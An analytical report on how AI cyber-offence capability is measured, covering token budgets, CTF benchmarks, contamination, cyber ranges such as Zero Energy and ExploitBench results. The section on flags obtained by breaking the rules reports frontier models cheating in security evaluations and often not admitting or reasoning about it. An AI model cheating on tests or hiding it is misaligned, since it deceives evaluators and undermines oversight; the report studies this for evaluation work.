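Testers usually stop an agent after a set number of tokens or turns to keep costs down. This mattered little when models got stuck early, because more time only produced more failed steps. But in March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations, published evidence that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private tasks and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

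Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so the return on each extra dollar diminishes quickly. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase, or about 4.3 doublings, and getting the same improvement again would take a billion tokens.

Individual attempts still cost little. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. A criminal interested in one target avoids the large bill that an evaluator faces for making many attempts at many tasks.

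Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. If ten attempts capped at $2 each all fail, the cost per success is infinite. If ten attempts at $10 each produce four successes, it is $25, and if ten attempts at $40 each produce five, it is $80. The middle budget is the most economical, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do regardless of cost should look at the highest one.

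*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes AISI's security data in a wider comparison. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted 71 CTF tasks, five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' scores were still rising at the limit, so these results understate what the models could do with more tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. One plausible reason is that a CTF agent can keep trying new ideas and find out for certain when one works. The testers' harness reported whether each attempt at a solution had succeeded, much as a contest server does.

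AISI has also calculated how the token budget affects a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthens the horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to 14. An independent study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, similarly found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

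The 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond any task the models attempted, unless AISI has added tasks longer than the 12-hour maximum it describes for its narrow security suite. The effect of the budget is easier to trust than the exact number, because AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Judging by the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work.

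The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month rate applied to those models at the lower budget, their horizon would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

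Bigger budgets can't explain all of the progress, because newer models also do better when the budget stays the same. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. This seems inconsistent with a frontier horizon of only 2 hours at that budget, but the 2-hour figure may describe the fitted trend, which both models exceeded. The benefit of a bigger budget also depends on training. A model that loses track of its work gains little from another 40 million tokens, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specifically to keep track of its work.

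### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally.

A higher pass@k score, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can easily be mistaken for an ability to solve new tasks when the model has only become more reliable at tasks it could already solve. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 30% per attempt, its pass@8 rises from 57% (1 − 0.9⁸) to 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). With 64 attempts, both the original and the improved model would succeed more than 99% of the time.

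A better test is therefore to give both versions many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better when each had one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then overtook them. Training seemed to have concentrated the models on approaches that usually worked, so they tried fewer of the rarer ones that solved a few extra problems. *DeepSeekMath* had reached a similar conclusion on a smaller scale.

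In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue instead that training can give a model new abilities. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider variety of problems. It then solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it got. They say earlier studies found no new abilities partly because training stopped too soon.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the length of training and the choice of tasks matter. Some of the disagreement is also about what it means to say a model can solve a task. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts can solve it in one sense, but running that many attempts would usually be too expensive. If a task has five steps and the model manages each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 100,000 tries. If practice on shorter tasks raises the success rate for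 each step to 60%, it completes the whole task about once in 13 tries. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but an observer who ran a thousand attempts before and after the practice would almost certainly conclude that it had learned to do something new.

CTF challenges would be a good place to test the question. In mathematics, a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which makes the original model look more capable than it is. A model can't realistically reach a random flag that way. The existing security results don't settle the question, partly because they use few attempts. For example, the rise in pass@8 from 10% to 88% on Random-Crypto would result if the success rate on every puzzle went from 1.3% to 23%. In that case, the untrained model would solve about 97% of the puzzles given 256 attempts. PrivEsc-LLM's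 trouble with container escapes also fits the reliability view, though that is only one scenario.

McFadyen and colleagues distinguish between reach and reliability when they compare generations of models. They count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, and measure reliability by how often the model solves the tasks within reach. On the CTF tasks, newer models improved on both measures, especially on harder tasks, and used fewer tokens. But five attempts can't show whether a newer model gained an ability or just succeeds more often at something older models could rarely do. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has only about a 2% chance of solving it at least twice in five attempts, while a model that solves it half the time has an 81% chance. If an older model had the first success rate and a newer model the second, the task would probably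 appear to be newly within reach, even though the older model could sometimes solve it. These comparisons also include everything that changed between models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

For someone worried about attacks, the distinction may matter less than the dispute suggests. If a long attack has 20 steps, each works 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt, the whole attack succeeds about 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. An improvement of nine percentage points on each step therefore makes the full attack nearly seven times as likely to work.

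Real attackers can often retry a failed step. If each step has a 90% chance of success, one independent retry raises it to 99%, so a model that notices its mistakes and recovers can get much further than its raw success rate implies. Larger budgets also help by allowing more retries. But retrying isn't always possible, because a failed exploit may crash the target or alert its defenders. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so people who buy and sell exploits value stability. In one ExploitBench task, Mythos Preview built an exploit for a patched flaw in V8 that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time.

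## What do capture-the-flag scores measure, and what do they miss?

Most of the evidence so far comes from scores on a few benchmarks. Their tasks range from puzzles for teenagers to flaws in widely used software, and the strongest models now solve nearly every task in several of them. How much a high score means depends on the benchmark, the number of attempts, and how much of real hacking the tasks leave out.

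### How the main benchmarks work

InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 student puzzles, is the easiest of these benchmarks. Doroshenko's newsletter, which tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, with one attempt per puzzle and a budget of 2 million tokens.

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) offers harder tasks. It contains 200 challenges, selected from 568 used in New York University's annual contest and checked by hand to make sure each still worked. The agent sees the description and files a contestant would have received. The challenge writers gave each one up to 500 points, based on how hard they thought it was. Cryptography and reverse engineering make up 103 of the 200 tasks and websites only 19, so a model could fail every web task and still score 90%.

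OpenAI tests its models on a filtered subset of these challenges, mostly from the hardest tier. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12. Its figure of 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max probably comes from this test. If so, and if every challenge were equally hard for the model, a success rate of only about 11% per attempt would be enough to produce that score.

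*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. It measures a task's difficulty by first-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it during the contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, AI agents succeeded in most attempts at tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, and no agent solved a longer one without hints. First-solve time is more objective than the points organisers assign, but it comes from the fastest of many teams, so a typical professional working alone would probably need longer.

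Models have since passed Cybench's 11-minute ceiling. *Section 3*, an online digest of the security chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% with one attempt per task, and that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its testing infrastructure, and no longer considers the benchmark informative about the strongest models.

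CyberGym, the bug-reproduction benchmark, covers 1,507 past flaws in 188 real software projects. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which cuts the gap between the two models from 16.5 points to about nine. A revision that large is a good reason not to read much into small differences on this test.

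AISI keeps its own suite private, so solutions are less likely to reach the public web, but outsiders can't check the tasks. The suite has 96 tasks, and AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the four tiers:

| Tier | Tasks | Who could typically solve them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | Someone with a technical background but little security experience |
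| Apprentice | 25 | Someone with roughly 1 to 3 years in security |
| Practitioner | 19 | Someone with 3 to 10 years |
| Expert | 8 | Someone with more than 10 years |

Success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But the expert tier has only eight tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points.

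### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest achievable score that their results no longer show which is better. That maximum may be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw. It suspects that the maximum is even lower than this implies, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. When any crash counts, Anthropic's strongest models succeed more than 95% of the time.

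| Benchmark | Recent high score | Room left to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100% (Claude Opus 4.6) | None |
| NYU CTF Bench | Probably 76% on OpenAI's subset, in 12 attempts (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | Unclear for the full 200 tasks |
| Cybench | 100% on 35 of 40 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview) | None |
| CyberGym | 83.1% (Mythos Preview), or 95.1% on Xiaomi's corrected version (MiMo-V2.6-Flash) | Little |
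| AISI's private suite | 73% on expert tasks (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Little, since newer results are higher |

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on several tests, so some commentators argued in the spring of 2026 that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking. Epoch AI attributes this confusion partly to saturated benchmarks and partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. When Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, the released version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The margins of error are wide (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the lead.

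Models quickly catch up with harder tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the benchmarks that still had room for scores to improve. By September OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, but the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. If the true figure is 65%, Astra has solved about two-thirds of the tasks that can be solved.

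Private test suites may last a little longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, a test based on real systems, while the previous flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%).

### Measuring in human hours

AISI also converts these results into a time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. If a model solves 95% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks, its horizon is half an hour at an 80% success rate and two hours at 50%.

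AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% threshold and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, so errors in those estimates directly affect the horizon. The measure also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for a model, which is true on average but has many exceptions.

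In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the revised rate multiplies the horizon by 5.9 instead of 2.8. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software-engineering results of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

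Lyptus Research's study, with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The studies show that recent progress is faster than the long-run average, but their exact rates depend on the tasks, the reliability threshold and the starting date.

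AISI can't extend its trend much further with this suite. Only six of the suite's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model fails reasonably often, and it no longer has enough of them.

Six tasks are also too few to measure a very high success rate precisely. A model that could solve only 80% of eight-hour tasks would still have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving six chosen at random, and one that could solve 99% would have a 94% chance. A perfect result on the six tasks could therefore plausibly come from a model with a horizon of eight hours or of several days. Both tested models clearly beat the February trend, but AISI says it is too early to tell whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

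AISI says that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

### What a puzzle leaves out

Every challenge in these benchmarks is known to have a solution. Zhang and colleagues wrote a script that solves each Cybench task, and Shao and colleagues dropped well over half of their original collection. Such checks are necessary because every model would fail a broken task. But with only solvable tasks, these benchmarks, like the PrivEsc-LLM test, don't measure false alarms or whether an agent can tell when to stop looking.

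The agent also has little to search. One Cybench task gives it eight files for a website protected by one-time passwords. One file exposes a username and password, and another contains a faulty check that lets an attacker get past the one-time password step. An agent can read all eight files in a few minutes, and at least one of them is certain to matter. CyberGym is more realistic in this respect because it uses entire programs, but it also gives the agent a description of the flaw, which narrows the search.

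Each capture-the-flag challenge has one goal, and most test a single skill. A real attack may require dozens of steps across several machines, and the result of each step determines what is possible in the next. At a contest held in April 2025 by Hack The Box, a security-training company, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as many as the human teams, but humans did far better on the final multi-step ones. These results come from Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), a report on a Hack The Box product launch. The models tested are also out of date. A year later, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts.

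An ordinary flag check doesn't penalise noise or damage. An agent that finds a password after 20 careful guesses earns the same point as one that makes 200,000 guesses and crashes the server twice. On a monitored network, the second agent would probably set off alarms or get locked out, and a defender who had hired it to test a live system would be angry about the crashes. More realistic tests are adding these pressures only gradually. Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI used in late 2026, had automated protection on its computers but no human or AI team responding to the attack (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

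The benchmarks also rarely test defence. Of the roughly fifteen that Epoch AI collected, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM explicitly tests defensive work, which it does by having models write rules that detect attacks. Most of the others measure how well a model builds exploits. A rising average across the benchmarks is therefore evidence of better offensive skill, but it takes separate tests to find out whether the same model has become equally good at patching or detection.

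### Puzzles with published solutions

Contest players publish write-ups of their solutions, and developers train language models on large parts of the public web, so a model's training data may include challenges it is later tested on. Researchers call this contamination. Cybench's flags never change, so a model that had memorized one could submit it without attacking anything. Random-Crypto prevents this by using fresh flags, but a model might still reuse a method memorized from a write-up.

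Zhang and colleagues built Cybench from recent contests to reduce the chance that models had seen the tasks in training. Nearly half of the tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for seven of the eight models they tested. This precaution no longer works, because models released in 2026 have probably trained on data from well after the last of those contests. The rise in Cybench scores to 100% reflects much better models, but nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it comes from recall.

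Researchers could check for memorization by comparing a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training cutoff. The two groups would have to be equally hard, and first-solve times could help match them. But 40 tasks are too few for a precise answer. If a model solved 14 of 20 older tasks and 10 of 20 newer ones, the difference could easily be chance.

CyberGym and the exploit benchmarks have a similar problem because the flaws they use are public, and the patches usually are too. OpenAI acknowledged the concern when it released GPT-6 Astra. It also tested the model on two new benchmarks, including a version of ExploitBench covering June to August 2026.

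A contaminated score can be a fair guide to the threat from known flaws and still exaggerate a model's ability to find new ones. Many attackers use published flaws that their victims haven't patched yet, and a model that remembers how to exploit one is useful to them. Memory helps much less with a zero-day, because no write-up of it exists yet.

### Credit for getting part of the way

A plain flag check gives no credit for partial progress. To measure that progress, Zhang and colleagues divided each Cybench task into subtasks, which are questions about successive steps. In the one-time-password task, the agent must name the file that exposes the login details, then the file with the faulty check, and so on up to the flag. GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly.

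But the questions also help the model. GPT-4o failed to name the file with the faulty check, but the next question included its name, and the model went on to get the flag. Its partial score therefore doesn't show how far it would have got alone. Zhang and colleagues report results without this guidance separately.

DeepRed, a benchmark from Delft University of Technology, avoids giving the agent hints by scoring its work afterwards. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) used public write-ups to divide ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the machine. One language model summarises the record of each run, and another marks which checkpoints the agent reached.

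The best pair of models agreed fairly well with human markers, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pairs of humans scored 0.78. But with a poor summariser, agreement fell below zero, apparently because the summary lost or distorted evidence the judge needed.

Ten models attempted each challenge three times. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35% of the checkpoints on average. Four others scored between 20% and 22%, and the weakest scored 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so scoring only the final flag would have shown almost none of these differences.

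The best AI systems available in April 2026, when the paper came out, might have scored above 35%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. Most of the ten models they tested were small or cheap, and the top scorer dated from the previous November. They did not test Mythos Preview, which was announced in April. All ten models also used the same general-purpose harness, with a limit of 60 steps per run.

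The token budget was probably low too. GPT-5.1 Codex Max seems to have used about 3 million tokens per challenge, while AISI allows up to 50 million in its larger tests. The paper gives the model's average as 31.9 million per challenge, but that figure makes more sense as a total for all ten challenges. Using that many tokens on each challenge would mean more than half a million per step and about $40 per challenge at the listed input price, yet the paper puts the cost of running all ten models on all ten challenges at around $70.

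OpenAI reported that the same model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, scored 76% on CTF challenges. The two scores don't contradict each other, because the tasks, harness, number of attempts and scoring method all differ. A score means little without those details. DeepRed provides good evidence that cheap models with small budgets often get lost partway through a challenge, usually after about 20 steps, but only weak evidence about anything else.

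Checkpoint scores can also mislead. Early checkpoints tend to be easier, so reaching 35% of them doesn't mean an agent is about a third of the way to breaking in. An agent that finds an unexpected route might also miss checkpoints based on a different solution, although Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case when they marked runs by hand.

### Flags obtained by breaking the rules

An agent may also get the flag by breaking the rules of the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its security tests, though nobody had prompted them to. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either forbidden or outside the scope of the task. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive.

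The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Cheating rates didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which led AISI to conclude that the details of training matter more than capability alone. The true rates could be higher, because the automated monitor that found the cases may have missed some. The rates count attempts, many of which presumably failed, so it would be wrong to subtract 14 points from GPT-5.4's score.

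How testers treat cheating can change a model's score. Suppose a model cheats in 14 of 100 runs. It solves 43 of the 86 honest runs and gets the flag in 12 of the other 14. Its score is 55% if testers count every flag, 43% if they treat cheating as failure, and 50% if they drop the runs that involve cheating. None of these is clearly correct, because the model might have solved some of the 14 honestly, and models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. The choice of rule moves the score by up to 12 percentage points, more than the gap between many competing models.

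Repeated attempts make cheating more likely to affect the score. If each run has a 14.1% chance of involving cheating, and runs are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one of five runs does. If the chance per run is 7.8%, the figure is 33%. Under pass@5, a task counts as solved if any of five attempts captures the flag, so one successful shortcut is enough to turn a failed task into a solved one.

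AISI reads the transcripts behind its published results to remove cases of cheating, and says that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This review takes time and can't always fix an evaluation. AISI describes METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol as significantly affected by cheating. Asking the models is also unreliable, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cases.

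### Why evaluators still use them

Cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, are more realistic than capture-the-flag challenges but worse at showing why an agent failed. When a model stalls halfway through a long attack, AISI can't tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of the plan. A challenge with a single flaw makes it much easier to distinguish these causes. If a model solves cryptography puzzles and fails at reverse engineering, the tester knows what to examine next.

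Short tasks also provide more data. AISI usually runs a model ten times on a range, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Seventy short tasks with five attempts at each give 350 results. These aren't fully independent, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, but they still allow models to be compared much more precisely. Because ranges give fewer results, AISI treats them as weaker evidence than short tasks when it estimates how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones.

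Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a new model, and a sealed container keeps the targets the same over time. This repeatability matters most in training experiments. Muzsai and colleagues needed to know whether a particular reward made Llama-3.1-8B better at recovering flags, and on a live network the score could have changed for many other reasons. Saturation isn't a problem in that kind of experiment, because a small model still fails many of the tasks.

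A low score can also be more informative than a high one. A CTF challenge leaves out many of the difficulties of a real attack, so a model that fails easy challenges despite good tools, a large budget and many attempts is unlikely to carry out a real attack alone. DeepRed's low scores are much less useful as evidence of this because its budgets are small. Evaluators can mostly no longer rule out danger this way for the strongest models, which now solve the easy challenges and many of the hard ones.

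## Do high scores carry over to real software and networks?

A model that solves isolated puzzles may still fail in a long attack or against software that nobody deliberately weakened. During 2026, evaluators made their tests more realistic in stages. They began with simulated company networks and past flaws in widely used programs, then moved on to a hardened network and to current products with no planted flaws.

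### Two simulated networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to get from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps form a chain, so a single obstacle can end a run.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten runs with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. AISI reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The seven unfinished runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement came from the three complete runs.

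A month later AISI published results for a newer version of the same model. It finished six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. The newer version also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It did so in three of ten runs. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

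The rise from three finished runs in ten to six on The Last Ones may reflect only a small change in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish about three runs in ten, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish about six. Detecting that difference by testing single steps would require a large number of tasks.

Neither range had anyone watching the network or any penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

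Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 27%. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

### What ten or twelve runs can show

Luck matters a great deal in ten runs. If a model's true success rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

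P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with true success rates from about 7% to 65%, a range called a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians choose the ends of the range so that three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time at the lower rate, and three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time at the upper rate.

If the chance of success on each run is p, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is p¹². Setting that to 2.5% gives p = 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%.

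| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The ranges for three and six successes overlap widely. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the split would be at least as uneven as six and three about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones therefore don't establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the April version or GPT-5.5, though its success on Cooling Tower suggests an improvement.

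These intervals account only for luck in repeated attempts at the same target. They don't show how a model would do on a different network, because a range counts as one example however many times the model attempts it. PrivEsc-LLM, for example, succeeded in every run on 11 Linux scenarios but failed most of its runs on the twelfth, so a test on any one of the first 11 would have been misleading about the twelfth.

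### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet for this detail, the NCSC's review found no complete route.

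According to Help Net Security, the network has three separate groups of Windows machines and accounts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have their own dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and endpoint protection monitors individual machines for malicious activity. The agent starts without login details on an attacker's machine connected to the network. Its goal is to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's built-in administrator. AISI gave it no further guidance and no internet access.

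| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Some news reports, such as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, say that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, but that was its fastest run, and the median run took almost three times as long. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

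GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, so the result didn't depend on an unusually large budget. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI says it hadn't seen this behaviour on any earlier range. It had also expected no model released in 2026 to solve this range, but two did the first time AISI used it.

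### How the test conditions affected the result

AISI's technical report lists many ways in which Zero Energy differs from a real attack:

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The models ran without their safeguards | The public versions might refuse the same task |
| No person or AI system responded to the attack | An intruder who set off an alarm could carry on |
| A group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, was off because it worked poorly in the simulation | Credential Guard makes it harder to steal login secrets from a computer's memory |
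| The systems had only patches from before September 2026 | Flaws fixed since then may still have been open |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems | This could make an attack either easier or harder |
| The goal was one administrator's password hash | The agent didn't have to find and remove data, or stay in the network unnoticed |
| A router fault exposed internal services | The agent could skip the first stage of the break-in |

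The router fault, the most awkward of these, let the agent disguise its connections as internal ones and directly reach protected services and the servers that manage accounts. AISI had intended the agent to break into the machines facing the outside world first and work inwards. AISI describes the agent's position as "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an attacker already had a foothold. Mathur reports that the next version will test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

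GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the fault alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded. Real networks also contain mistakes their owners haven't noticed, and finding them is part of an attacker's job. But these runs can't show whether either Astra model would have got in from outside without the fault.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is reasonable for this simulation, but the models could do worse against a company whose security team can disconnect a suspicious machine in the middle of a 15-hour attack.

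Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided. He notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which is one reason to take this possibility seriously. The same article says the tests show that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but the Zero Energy results can't confirm it, because AISI has so far published them only for OpenAI's models.

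### From triggering a flaw to using it

A network attack often succeeds by exploiting several fairly simple mistakes together. ExploitBench instead tests how far an agent can get against one heavily protected program, Chrome's V8 engine. For each of 41 past flaws, Lee and Brumley gave the agent V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The agent has to work out from the patch how to exploit an unpatched copy, as an attacker might do just after a software update comes out. This doesn't test whether the agent can find flaws on its own.

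V8's standard protections stayed on, including an internal sandbox that confines the damage from a flaw to a limited region of memory. V8 is hard to exploit even with access to the patch. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each such flaw against the version of V8 in use at the time.

Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. The table shows the number of flaws for which at least one run reached each level.

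| Level reached | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 40 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 5 | 24 | 23 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 0 | 12 | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| Gained some access beyond it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

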